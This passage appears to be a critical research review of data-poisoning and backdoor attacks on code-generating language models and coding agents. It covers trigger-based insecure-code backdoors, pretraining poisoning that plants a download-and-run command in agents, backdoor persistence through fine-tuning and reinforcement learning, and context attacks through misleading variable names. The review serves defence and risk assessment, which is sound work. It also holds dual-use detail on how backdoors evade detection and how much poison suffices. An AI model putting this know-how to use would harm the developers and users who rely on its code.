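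Longer training weakened the attack. For path traversal, the older attack succeeded on over 70% of scripts after two passes over the data and on 45% after ten. Aghakhani and colleagues had expected the opposite, because image classifiers tend to fit poisoned data more closely with more training. The models were slower to learn cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets a stranger's code run in a visitor's browser. Aghakhani and colleagues suspect that the insecure code was too unfamiliar, because it appeared only seven times in 18,310 public repositories, compared with 504 times for the equivalent path traversal code.

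These rates are higher than an outside attacker should expect, for two reasons. The researchers put the planted files straight into the training set, so the rates apply only if a developer collects the files and keeps them. The 160 files were also variations on ten originals, so a data team that removes near-duplicates might have discarded most of them. Aghakhani and colleagues mention this defence but think an attacker could evade it.

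The evidence that poisoning leaves normal performance intact is weaker than it appears. The smaller CodeGen model solves only about 5% of HumanEval at the first attempt, so its score has little room to fall. Cotroneo and colleagues measured how closely the output matched a reference answer, character by character, but a snippet can score well on that measure without working. They found no statistically significant change in the two pretrained models and concluded that the attack is hard to detect. A careful tester might still find a difference that such a rough measure misses.

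These models are small and old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) repeated these attacks and a later one called CodeBreaker on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters to test a scanner.

### A backdoor that responds to formatting

Tran and colleagues took the role of an attacker who publishes a finished model. Their main experiments started from the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The trigger was the formatting style of the programmer's existing code, such as its indentation and line breaks. Many teams apply these conventions automatically, and 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforce a style on contributors. The attacker therefore doesn't need access to anyone's prompts, because the victim's own tools supply the trigger.

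They trained a separate model for each of five flaws and tested each model on 800 synthetic Python scripts, between 170 and 618 real scripts that performed a relevant task, and 1,000 real scripts picked at random. Each cell gives the share of completions that the static analyser CodeQL flagged, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Flaw | Synthetic scripts | Task-related real scripts | Random real scripts |
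|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, poor checking of input | 94.9% / 3.2% | 90.9% / 5.8% | 46.8% / 1.4% |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 87.6% / 12.8% | 64.8% / 5.4% | 29.8% / 0.0% |
| CWE-78, command injection | 93.0% / 24.4% | 80.9% / 3.6% | 30.8% / 0.4% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 94.1% / 17.7% | 95.2% / 9.5% | 83.2% / 0.6% |
| CWE-89, SQL injection | 67.2% / 25.3% | 35.3% / 1.1% | 1.0% / 0.0% |

The 95% reported in the abstract is the result for poor input checking on synthetic scripts. On random real scripts, the SQL injection backdoor produced flawed code in 1% of cases. Averaged over the five flaws, the trigger adds 71 percentage points to the rate of flawed code on synthetic scripts, 68 on task-related ones and 38 on random ones. The task-related figure is more relevant to a team that writes database code all day, while the random figure is closer to what a programmer with mixed work would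 see.

The cross-site scripting result in the last column is odd. The triggered model wrote these flaws in 83.2% of the random scripts and the original model in none, though few random scripts have any reason to build a web page. The triggered model may have been adding web code where none belonged, which a programmer would probably notice. Tran and colleagues checked these completions for flaws but did not report whether they did what the script required.

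Some of the poisoned models could be detected without the trigger. On task-related scripts, poisoning raised the untriggered rate of cross-site scripting flaws from 1.2% to 9.5%, or from about 3 scripts in 251 to about 24. A tester who ran the original and poisoned models on those scripts would see the difference without knowing the trigger. The untriggered rate barely rose for poor input checking, the example Tran and colleagues use to illustrate their attack's stealth. Stealth also depended on using an unusually distinctive style as the trigger. With four other popular styles as triggers, the models wrote command injection flaws on 48% to 54% of untriggered synthetic prompts, compared with 18.1% for the original model.

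The poisoned models also got worse at programming. Tran and colleagues report an average loss of 5.4% on HumanEval and MBPP, but their results for the five models average to a loss of 6.8 percentage points. The SQL injection model, which had the least effective backdoor, lost the most, falling from 85.4% to 73.8% on HumanEval. A buyer who saw a drop that large between a base model and a version presented as an improvement would have good reason to ask about it.

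The attack also worked on other models, though less evenly than the paper's text suggests. On synthetic scripts, triggered rates ran from 71.7% to 95.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and from 27.5% to 82.5% for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Llama's rates were higher on all five flaws, although Tran and colleagues write that its extensive safety training made it harder to poison. Their table gives the DeepSeek model an average gap of 48.6 points between triggered and untriggered prompts, but they report it as 62.4.

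None of these rates can be used to estimate the risk from poisoned files scattered through a dataset. The final stage of training used between 13,638 and 32,706 examples, depending on the flaw, and half of them taught the flaw. Aghakhani and colleagues poisoned only 0.2% of theirs. Tran and colleagues also mixed their poisoned set with about 100,000 ordinary examples in a single training run on a 7-billion-parameter model. The attack failed, and in every test the rate of flawed code stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. This is some evidence that the attacker needs to control the whole training process. But the rates are so close that the run may barely have changed the model, so the test is worth repeating.

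### Attempts to repair a poisoned model

One way to repair a poisoned model is fine-pruning, which removes parts of the network that are mostly inactive on clean data and then trains the rest on more clean data. Schuster and colleagues found that this worked well on GPT-2. The weak encryption mode went from the top suggestion in every test file to the top suggestion in none, and ordinary accuracy fell by about two points. Pythia's accuracy fell by seven. Fine-pruning was less effective on the smaller CodeGen model, where Aghakhani and colleagues used it to cut the older attack's success rate on path traversal from 80% to 55%, and TrojanPuzzle's from 55% to 25%.

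Fine-pruning also depends on the repair data being free of poison. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files into the 10,000 used for the repair, three passes of training did not weaken any of the attacks. Finding such files is hard. Schuster and colleagues tested two detectors that look for unusual activity inside the model. Even with examples of the poison to work from, the detectors wrongly flagged between 18% and 90% of legitimate files.

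Tran and colleagues tested several defences against their formatting backdoor, all on synthetic scripts. They tried safety prompts on the 32-billion-parameter model. They tested clean fine-tuning by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 secure scripts. They also tried BEEAR on the 7-billion-parameter model. This method looks for the change a backdoor causes in a model's internal activity and trains the model to behave safely despite it. The table gives the share of triggered completions that contained the flaw.

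| Flaw | 32B, no defence | 32B, safety prompt | 7B, no defence | 7B, clean fine-tuning | 7B, BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-20, poor checking of input | 94.9% | 94.9% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| CWE-22, path traversal | 87.6% | 87.2% | 85.8% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| CWE-78, command injection | 93.0% | 93.2% | 90.7% | 82.3% | 87.8% |
| CWE-79, cross-site scripting | 94.1% | 94.1% | 85.8% | 84.6% | 80.7% |
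| CWE-89, SQL injection | 67.2% | 67.2% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 57.8% |

Safety prompts had no effect. The ten prompts that Tran and colleagues list give general advice, such as validating inputs and using trusted libraries, so the result may not hold for a prompt that names the exact flaw.

Tran and colleagues overstate how well the backdoor survived the other two defences. They write that success stayed above 80% for every flaw under BEEAR, but their table shows 57.8% for SQL injection. They also write that the model still produced flawed code more than 75% of the time after fine-tuning, but the figure for SQL injection is 60.2%. The attack survived both defences, though each cut its success rate in the weakest case by 12 to 15 percentage points. BEEAR was run with its published data and settings, and a version adapted to code might do better.

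Clean fine-tuning also raised the rate of command injection without the trigger from 22.3% to 41.6%, so the repaired model was more dangerous to everyone who didn't use the trigger style. These figures need checking, because exactly the same pair appears for command injection in a separate test, in which the clean scripts came in many formatting styles. One of the two results may be a copying error.

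Only SVEN, a learned prompt that steers a model towards secure code, greatly reduced the triggered rate, to about 20%. It did so largely by breaking the output, as the share of code that compiled fell from 99% to 53%. If all the flawed completions compiled, about 38% of the code that compiled was still vulnerable. SVEN also cut a clean model's score on coding problems from 78.5% to 66.6%. Scanning the finished code with CodeShield, a tool from Meta, did no better. It caught 74.1% of the triggered command injection flaws and none of those in the three other classes that Tran and colleagues report.

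### What to ask the maker of a fine-tuned model

These experiments all used models that complete or write short pieces of code. None trained a poisoned model further with reinforcement learning, as makers of coding agents do, so the results are weak evidence about the leading commercial agents. They apply most directly to a company that fine-tunes an open model on downloaded data or installs a fine-tuned model from a public site. Such a company can't rely on its programmers to catch the flaws. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), which is about a different attack, reports that many participants in its own user study and an earlier one were unaware of the danger and accepted vulnerable suggestions.

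Some questions concern scattered files:

- Which datasets did you use, in which versions, and who could add to them? A popular source is not necessarily a safe one. In 2020, as Schuster and colleagues noted, some 600 stars on GitHub put a Python project among the top 5,000, and online services sold stars.
- How many training examples deal with operations such as database queries or encryption, and how many separate authors wrote them? The total size of the dataset is less informative, since a hundred or so bad examples can work in a large set.
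- Did you remove near-duplicates, and did your security filters read comments and documentation as well as working code? Aghakhani and colleagues recommend checking both.

Others concern the model as a whole:

- Who ran the training, on whose machines, and what record ties these weights to that run?
- Which base model did you start from, and how do the two compare on coding and security tests? An unexplained loss on the first or a rise in one type of flaw on the second is a reason to investigate.
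- If you trained the model further to remove possible backdoors, where did the clean data come from? Data from the original source may contain the same poison.

A malicious maker can lie in answer to these questions, so the buyer should run the base model and the fine-tuned one on the same security-sensitive tasks, using the company's own code with its usual formatting. If a coding style triggers a backdoor, outside testers who don't use that style can miss it. A team that uses the style includes it in nearly every prompt, so that team has the best chance of seeing the effect. Yan and colleagues also show that a user can scan a finished model for specific flaws without access to its training data.

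If a fine-tuned model has no accountable publisher, it may be safer for a company to fine-tune the original base model itself. The company then avoids relying on an unknown publisher, but it has to answer the questions about the fine-tuning data.

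## Judging the risk from poisoned pretraining data

A company that fine-tunes a base model still inherits whatever the model learned in pretraining. The risk depends heavily on how much of the pretraining text an attacker has to supply. If the attacker needs a fixed share of the training data, the largest models are the hardest to poison, because their developers collect the most text. If a fixed number of documents is enough, a larger training set doesn't protect the model and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

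The two answers differ greatly for a model like GLM-5, whose base model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. An attacker who needs 0.1% of the data would have to supply 28.5 billion tokens. In the largest published experiment, about 420,000 tokens were enough, which would be one in every 68 million of GLM-5's training tokens.

### From a fixed share to a fixed number

Early experiments set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models as chatbots and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.

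The study tested four attacks. Three used a trigger meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat a private prompt or obey harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a product or a false fact. All but the backdoor for harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish attack survived even when only 0.001% of the training data, or 1 million tokens, was poisoned. But every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so the experiment could not show whether a larger corpus would have diluted the poison.

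In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues varied the number of poisoned documents and the size of the corpus separately. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model read 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual number of tokens, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They poisoned each combination with 100, 250 or 500 documents and ran each setup three times, for 72 models in all.

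The target behaviour was gibberish after a trigger. To measure it, they used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

Text with a perplexity of 200 is as unpredictable as a series of random picks from 200 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the increase at which they noticed the text degrading.

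With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual corpus and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the effect stayed about the same while the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. The backdoor also appeared after each model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

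A second experiment tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters (unrelated to the older code completion model of the same name), from a point halfway through its original run. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had been trained on. The attack needed somewhat more of them when many fell into the same training step.

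The pattern also held in fine-tuning. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo switched language in over 80% of triggered trials after training on 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Similarly, when Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the clean data for a code model, most of the attack's success remained.

Further training on clean text weakened the language-switching backdoor, but slowly. In one run, Souly and colleagues inserted five poisoned batches shortly before the end of Pythia's 143,000 training steps, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further drop of the same size took a multiple of the training needed for the previous one. In other runs, the speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been spread, but the researchers could not explain why from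 only three such runs.

These results are good evidence that a larger corpus does not dilute a simple backdoor much, at least up to 260 billion tokens. They are weaker evidence about harm to programmers, because someone whose code model suddenly prints gibberish will notice and stop using it. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish output because they could measure it during pretraining, and they left open whether more complex behaviour, such as harmful actions by an agent, needs more data.

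### A hostile command planted in pretraining

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with 0.1% of the tokens poisoned. The poisoned text was meant to make the models produce a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. They first fine-tuned it on about 140,000 examples, roughly half of them terminal tasks. Next they applied DPO with about 9,400 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks that a program could check. They trained every poisoned model three times and tested it after each stage on about 1,000 prompts.

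Two types of trigger gave very different results. A rare trigger is text that almost never occurs naturally, so the attacker also has to place it somewhere the agent will read it. An ordinary trigger is harmless-looking text that already occurs in the victim's work. The table gives the share of prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. That share is much higher than the rate for a single try.

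| Trigger | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
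| Ordinary | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |

The low rates after pretraining may understate the backdoor's strength, because a base model has not yet learned the format in which users and agents exchange messages. Hu and colleagues think the backdoor emerged once fine-tuning had taught the model that format. A developer who tested only the base model could miss most of the problem.

After fine-tuning, the ordinary trigger worked 92.0% of the time in versions that the planted documents had never contained, compared with 92.2% in versions that they had contained. An attacker would therefore not need to predict the exact text on a victim's machine.

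Part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may come from differences in the prompts. The rare trigger appeared in context attached to unrelated tasks, such as searching files or reading logs, and the researchers excluded requests to download or install anything. The ordinary trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where a command to download and run something would be a more natural answer.

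The controls show that the poison caused the command. However, the published tests of the poisoned models without a trigger cover only a standard set of command-line tasks and the rare-trigger tasks, not the set-up requests. The backdoor might respond partly to set-up requests even without the trigger, which would make it more dangerous to users but easier for a tester to find.

Success rose with model size on average, but repeated runs of the same model differed widely. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter agents ended with success rates from 24.4% to 83.5%, and the best of the 0.6-billion-parameter agents reached 30.6%. The 4-billion-parameter agents were more consistent, at 87.9% to 96.7%. The results also depended on the style of the planted documents. When the documents were written in a second style, the largest agents produced the command on 3.2% of prompts containing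 the ordinary trigger and on none containing the rare one.

Poisoning did no visible damage to ordinary performance. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, and the unpoisoned one averaged 58.3%. After full training, the poisoned agents matched the reference command exactly on 11.5% of tasks and the unpoisoned agent on 11.9%. These low scores show that the agents were limited, although a command can be correct without matching the reference. The attack test prompted the agent for a command in a single reply and searched the text for the hostile one. It did not follow an agent through many steps of work on a real project.

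### Smaller amounts of poison

The attack became much weaker at lower poison rates. Hu and colleagues tested the rare trigger on the 4-billion-parameter model, with one training run per poison rate. When 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned, the agent produced the command on 20.0% of prompts in 32 tries, at the top of the range for that model. The share of prompts fell to 0.8% at a poison rate of 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents.

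Hu and colleagues emphasise that the backdoor survived at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%. The same run produced no hostile commands without the trigger, so the effect is probably real but tiny. The difference between 1.4% and 0.8% is about six prompts in 1,000. The rates in a single try were 0.07% and 0.04%. Some agents poisoned at the full rate produced the command on up to 1.0% of untriggered prompts in 32 tries, which is close to the triggered rates here.

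In five further runs, the researchers planted only 250 documents. These runs covered all three model sizes and both types of trigger, but not every combination. None of the finished agents produced the command. Four of the runs used smaller corpora, of 15 or 40 billion tokens, so the poison made up a larger share of the training data than it would have in the main experiment.

This looks like a direct contradiction of the success with 250 documents a year earlier, but the documents differ greatly in length. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents of 1,680 tokens on average. Those of Hu and colleagues work out at about 200. Counting tokens gives a fairer comparison:

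250 × 1,680 = 420,000

0.0005% of 100 billion = 500,000

0.1% of 100 billion = 100 million

| Study and behaviour | Documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 100 | 168,000 | 0.00006% | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Succeeded in all three runs |
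| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 250 | 50,000 | 0.00005% | 0.0% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 2,500 | 500,000 | 0.0005% | 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, command, rare trigger, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 10.5% in 32 tries, average of three runs |
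| Hu and colleagues, command, ordinary trigger, 4 billion parameters | 500,000 | 100 million | 0.1% | 92.7% in 32 tries, average of three runs |

About 420,000 poisoned tokens, in 250 documents, reliably made a 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish, but 500,000 barely affected an agent a third of that size when the goal was to make it produce a hostile command. The amount of poison needed therefore depends on the target behaviour, and probably also on the length and style of the documents, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference. Gibberish survived post-training with 1 million poisoned tokens, while obedience to harmful requests did not survive even with 100 million.

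The 92.7% result used roughly 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents that produced gibberish. That ratio doesn't measure how much harder the command is to plant, because Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues tested finished agents. Nobody has published a run of the 4-billion-parameter agent with the ordinary trigger and between 250 and 500,000 poisoned documents. The attack might reach a high success rate near the bottom of that range or only near the top, and the risk is much greater if it does so near the bottom.

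The newer experiments also don't settle whether share or number matters for a hostile command. In the main runs every model read the same 100 billion tokens, so the two were tied together. A few additional runs used 50,000 documents with the rare trigger in corpora of different sizes:

| Parameters | Corpus | Share poisoned | Command produced in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
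| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The three rates differ, though they should be similar if only the number of documents mattered. They also don't fall from top to bottom, which they should do if only the share mattered. The middle result is higher than any of the three 1.7-billion-parameter runs with ten times as many poisoned documents, which reached 9.4% at most. Each row has only one run, so chance differences between training runs could explain much of this. A firmer answer would take several runs at each size with the number of documents held fixed.

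### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024) drew wide attention to the idea that a backdoor can outlast safety training. Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a particular year. In one case the trigger made the model write vulnerable code. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the backdoors could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses examples chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. In some cases adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better.

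In that experiment, Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors after pretraining by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

Souly and colleagues found later training much more effective. They taught poisoned models to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training against the language-switching backdoor. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly reduced the backdoor's success but did not remove it. For Pythia, the training brought success close to zero. The test favoured the developer because the training directly targeted the planted behaviour, which a real developer would have to guess. The researchers state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack that survives realistic post-training.

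Hu and colleagues used post-training data that contained nothing aimed at the hostile command, and the backdoor survived. DPO changed the attack's success rates by at most about one percentage point, and reinforcement learning by at most about four. Their results can't be used to measure how much of the backdoor fine-tuning removed, because the base models could not yet use the message format and so gave no fair baseline.

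A second study from October 2026, *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), does have a starting point. It looked at agents that repair software. In its scenario, a supplier delivers a model that already has a backdoor, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further. The backdoor was meant to make the agent send a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned the model on 5,000 successful trajectories and used tasks from a separate collection for reinforcement learning. Each rate comes from 100 triggered prompts with one try each.

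| Parameters | On delivery | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Zhan and colleagues add that reinforcement learning can strengthen a backdoor, because the attack success rate for the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% in a test with the trigger placed earlier in the task. The increase was six prompts in a single training run, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether it would happen again.

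One explanation for why a backdoor can survive further training considers a single training step. A step on ordinary data changes the model's parameters in a direction that improves its performance on ordinary tasks. The backdoor weakens if that change also makes the hostile response less likely, and stays if the change has little effect on that response. Training can therefore erase a backdoor without targeting it, but this isn't guaranteed. The analysis covers only one small step, so it can't predict the result of thousands.

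The choice of data for further training seems to matter. For the 7-billion-parameter model, 3,100 extra updates on the same fine-tuning data lowered the attack's success rate only from 20% to 17%. A similar amount of training on fresh trajectories then cut it from 17% to 2%. This result is promising, but the fresh data came from failed attempts at tasks, and Zhan and colleagues did not establish whether the agent remained useful afterwards.

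A supplier can also prepare a backdoor to survive the developer's training. When the supplier did further work on the model before delivery, the backdoor's success rate at the end of that training was 22%, 76% and 36% for the three model sizes, from smallest to largest. These figures apply only to a supplier who controls the model's parameters.

The 30-billion-parameter results need particular caution because the backdoored model performed so poorly. The clean model solved 33.7% of 300 repair tasks. Inserting the backdoor cut this to 6.7%, and it was 4.7% after the developer's training. A developer would be unlikely to accept such a model, and its results give little idea of how a backdoor would fare in a large model that still worked well.

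Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues also found, in *Kerkoporta* (November 2026), that reinforcement learning left a backdoor intact. In unfamiliar code repositories, with real agent software such as Claude Code, the attack's success rate went from 94.8% before reinforcement learning to 96.2% after it for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 84.1% to 83.8% for a 9-billion-parameter one. But in their scenario the attacker runs the reinforcement learning, to restore coding ability that the poisoned fine-tuning had damaged, and then publishes the model. The result therefore does not show whether the backdoor would survive an independent developer's training.

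The fine-tuning results also suggest that about a hundred poisoned examples are not always enough. The attack never worked in unfamiliar repositories with up to roughly 240 poisoned trajectories alongside 2,400 clean ones. It began to work with about 600, and its success rate exceeded 84% with about 1,200. Teaching an agent to act on a trigger in the middle of a long task appears to take more examples than teaching a chatbot to switch languages.

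All three studies of agents found that reinforcement learning removed little or none of the poisoning's effect, but all used small amounts of it. Syros and colleagues trained for 12 to 22 steps, Zhan and colleagues for 150 steps, and Hu and colleagues on 200 tasks. The GLM-5 team, by comparison, used more than 10,000 software engineering environments. A developer shouldn't count on reinforcement learning to remove the effect of poisoning, though nobody has tested whether training at GLM-5's scale would.

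### How far the results reach

The largest model in the pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of GLM-5's data. The only pretraining experiment on agents used models of at most 4 billion parameters. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off, but three small sizes are a weak basis for that forecast. They also note that many developers now add a middle stage of training on selected high-quality data, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown.

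Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend with size in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a rival. Before fine-tuning, the bias was about equally strong at all sizes. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it and the two largest kept less than 15%. This attack had no trigger and changed a preference, so clean training may act on it differently, but the result is still a reason not to assume that larger models always retain poison better.

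All the pretraining experiments also put the poison straight into the training data. A real attacker has to get it there, and Graf and colleagues are among the few who have estimated the odds. They looked at comments on other people's web pages, working with saved copies so as not to post anything on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those then passed an open filtering pipeline:

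0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on random pages would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the corpus. Graf and colleagues consider that achievable. Their estimate overstates the success rate by treating every page with comments as open to the attacker, but an attacker could also save effort by skipping pages without comments.

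The target of 250 is more doubtful because it comes from the gibberish experiment, which used much longer documents. Those averaged 1,680 tokens, while the inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens. So 250 comments would contain about 12,500 tokens, or 3% of the 420,000 that produced gibberish. Matching that total would take about 8,400 comments in the final corpus. Matching the 100 million tokens behind the 92.7% result would take about 2 million, if such short comments could produce the behaviour at all.

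Wikipedia is the other route researchers often mention. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of it, which they equate to 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. But Graf and colleagues report that all of Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version of the corpus, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.27% figure. One figure measures text and the other counts documents, but the gap is large enough that 0.27% should not serve as evidence that an attacker could reach 0.1% of a modern corpus.

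No one has yet published measurements of how well commercial developers' own filters catch poisoned pretraining data. Graf and colleagues used an open pipeline, and the other pretraining studies did not try to get their poison past any filter. A commercial filter could catch far more of the poison than the open pipeline did, or far less.

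## Testing whether hostile context changes the code a model writes

An attacker who has no influence over a model's training can still influence what it reads. This leaves the model unchanged but can make the code it returns harmful. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) distinguishes attacks that corrupt a model's instructions from attacks that corrupt the material it reasons from, such as a code example it treats as good practice. A corrupted example needn't contain a command, so a filter that looks for commands may miss it.

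Hostile material can come from project files that an assistant collects automatically, a searchable collection of code examples, documentation or a rule file. The access an attacker needs ranges from control of everything the model receives to control of one file on a public website.

### Control over the whole request

In *Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on LLM-Based Code Completion*, Jenko, Mündler and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker the most access. Their attacker controls the input to a completion service, for instance through a malicious editor plug-in, and adds the same short comment to every request. They prepared a separate comment for each of 16 types of flaw and tested each comment on four new tasks, with 100 completions per task. They checked the code for flaws with CodeQL, using rules chosen for each flaw, which was 98% accurate in a manual check.

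The share of vulnerable completions rose by around 50 percentage points, from 22% to 73% for GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. Comments prepared on two smaller open models were less effective against GPT-3.5 but still raised its rate to 55% and 59%.

On ordinary programming problems, the attacked models lost less than 22% of their original pass rate, and GPT-3.5 and GitHub Copilot lost almost nothing. The assistants therefore stayed useful, but these problems were separate from the security tasks, so the pass rates don't show whether the vulnerable completions worked.

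These models are now several generations old, and Jenko and colleagues left coding agents to future work. The access requirement also makes the attack less important. A malicious plug-in can already run commands with the user's privileges, so an attacker who controls one has more direct ways to do harm. However, flawed code could remain in a product long after the user removes the plug-in.

### Misleading names in shared files

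In *XOXO*, Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who can commit code to the victim's project. The attacker renames items such as variables in a shared file, without changing what the program does, and the victim's assistant includes that file in its prompt. They tested eight models on Python tasks that had both functional and security tests. They counted an attack as successful only when previously correct code still passed every functional test but now failed a security test.

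On average, the attack succeeded on 52.3% of the tasks that a model had originally solved. The rate was 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 and 50% for GPT-4.1. The abstract reports 73.2% because that average also includes two tests of ordinary bugs. The models' original scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests a set of only 25 tasks. GPT-4.1's result would then be 6 successes in 12, with a confidence interval from 25% to 75%.

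The attacker also searched for an edit to each task, using more than 4,000 queries on average for GPT-4.1 and for Claude. The 50% is therefore the share of tasks for which the search found an edit that worked, and a single edit would succeed far less often. On most of the open models, an unguided search did nearly as well as one guided by the model's confidence (60.3% against 62.6% for Codestral). This suggests that small changes in naming can affect whether a model writes secure or insecure code, so innocent renaming may occasionally do the same.

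Štorek and colleagues also made Copilot suggest code open to SQL injection by renaming one variable. The attack worked across several sessions and still worked when they moved the variable to another file. They believe the vendor has since fixed this case. The attacker needs a local copy of the victim's set-up to find an edit, and the edit is not guaranteed to work in a different context.

*NameTrap* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested a similar attack on coding agents. The attacker only needs to publish a Python file with misleading names, and doesn't need to know which agent or model the victim uses. The researchers took files from 31 popular projects, removed lines that static analysers had flagged as risky, and asked agents to fill the gaps. They kept a file only if none of ten completions of the original version contained the target flaw.

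They compared the misleading names with random and neutral ones. The table gives the share of readable completions that contained the target flaw, averaged over four types of flaw.

| Agent | Neutral names | Random names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aider | 8.0% | 20.0% | 56.0% |
| OpenCode | 13.1% | 17.7% | 30.8% |
| mini-swe-agent | 8.0% | 5.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 10.0% | 25.0% |
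| Codex | 3.9% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| OpenHands | 1.3% | 10.4% | 23.4% |

The misleading-name results all come from one open model, Qwen-3.5-27B, running inside the six agents. The rows for Claude Code and Codex therefore don't measure how Anthropic's or OpenAI's own models behave.

Chang and colleagues report a 0% flaw rate for the original files, but they had selected the files for that result. A file that produces the flaw 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of producing none in ten runs. Random names are a fairer baseline, and misleading names raised the rate by 13 to 36 percentage points compared with them.

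The attack also worked on other models and on requests in Traditional Chinese, and its success rate reached 75% for some pairs of agent and model. A security reminder in the prompt did not reliably prevent it. The same two static analysers guided the choice of names and graded the results, so any false alarms could have inflated the rates. The code only had to parse as Python, so the rates don't measure how often the flawed code worked.

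### Poisoned examples in a searchable collection

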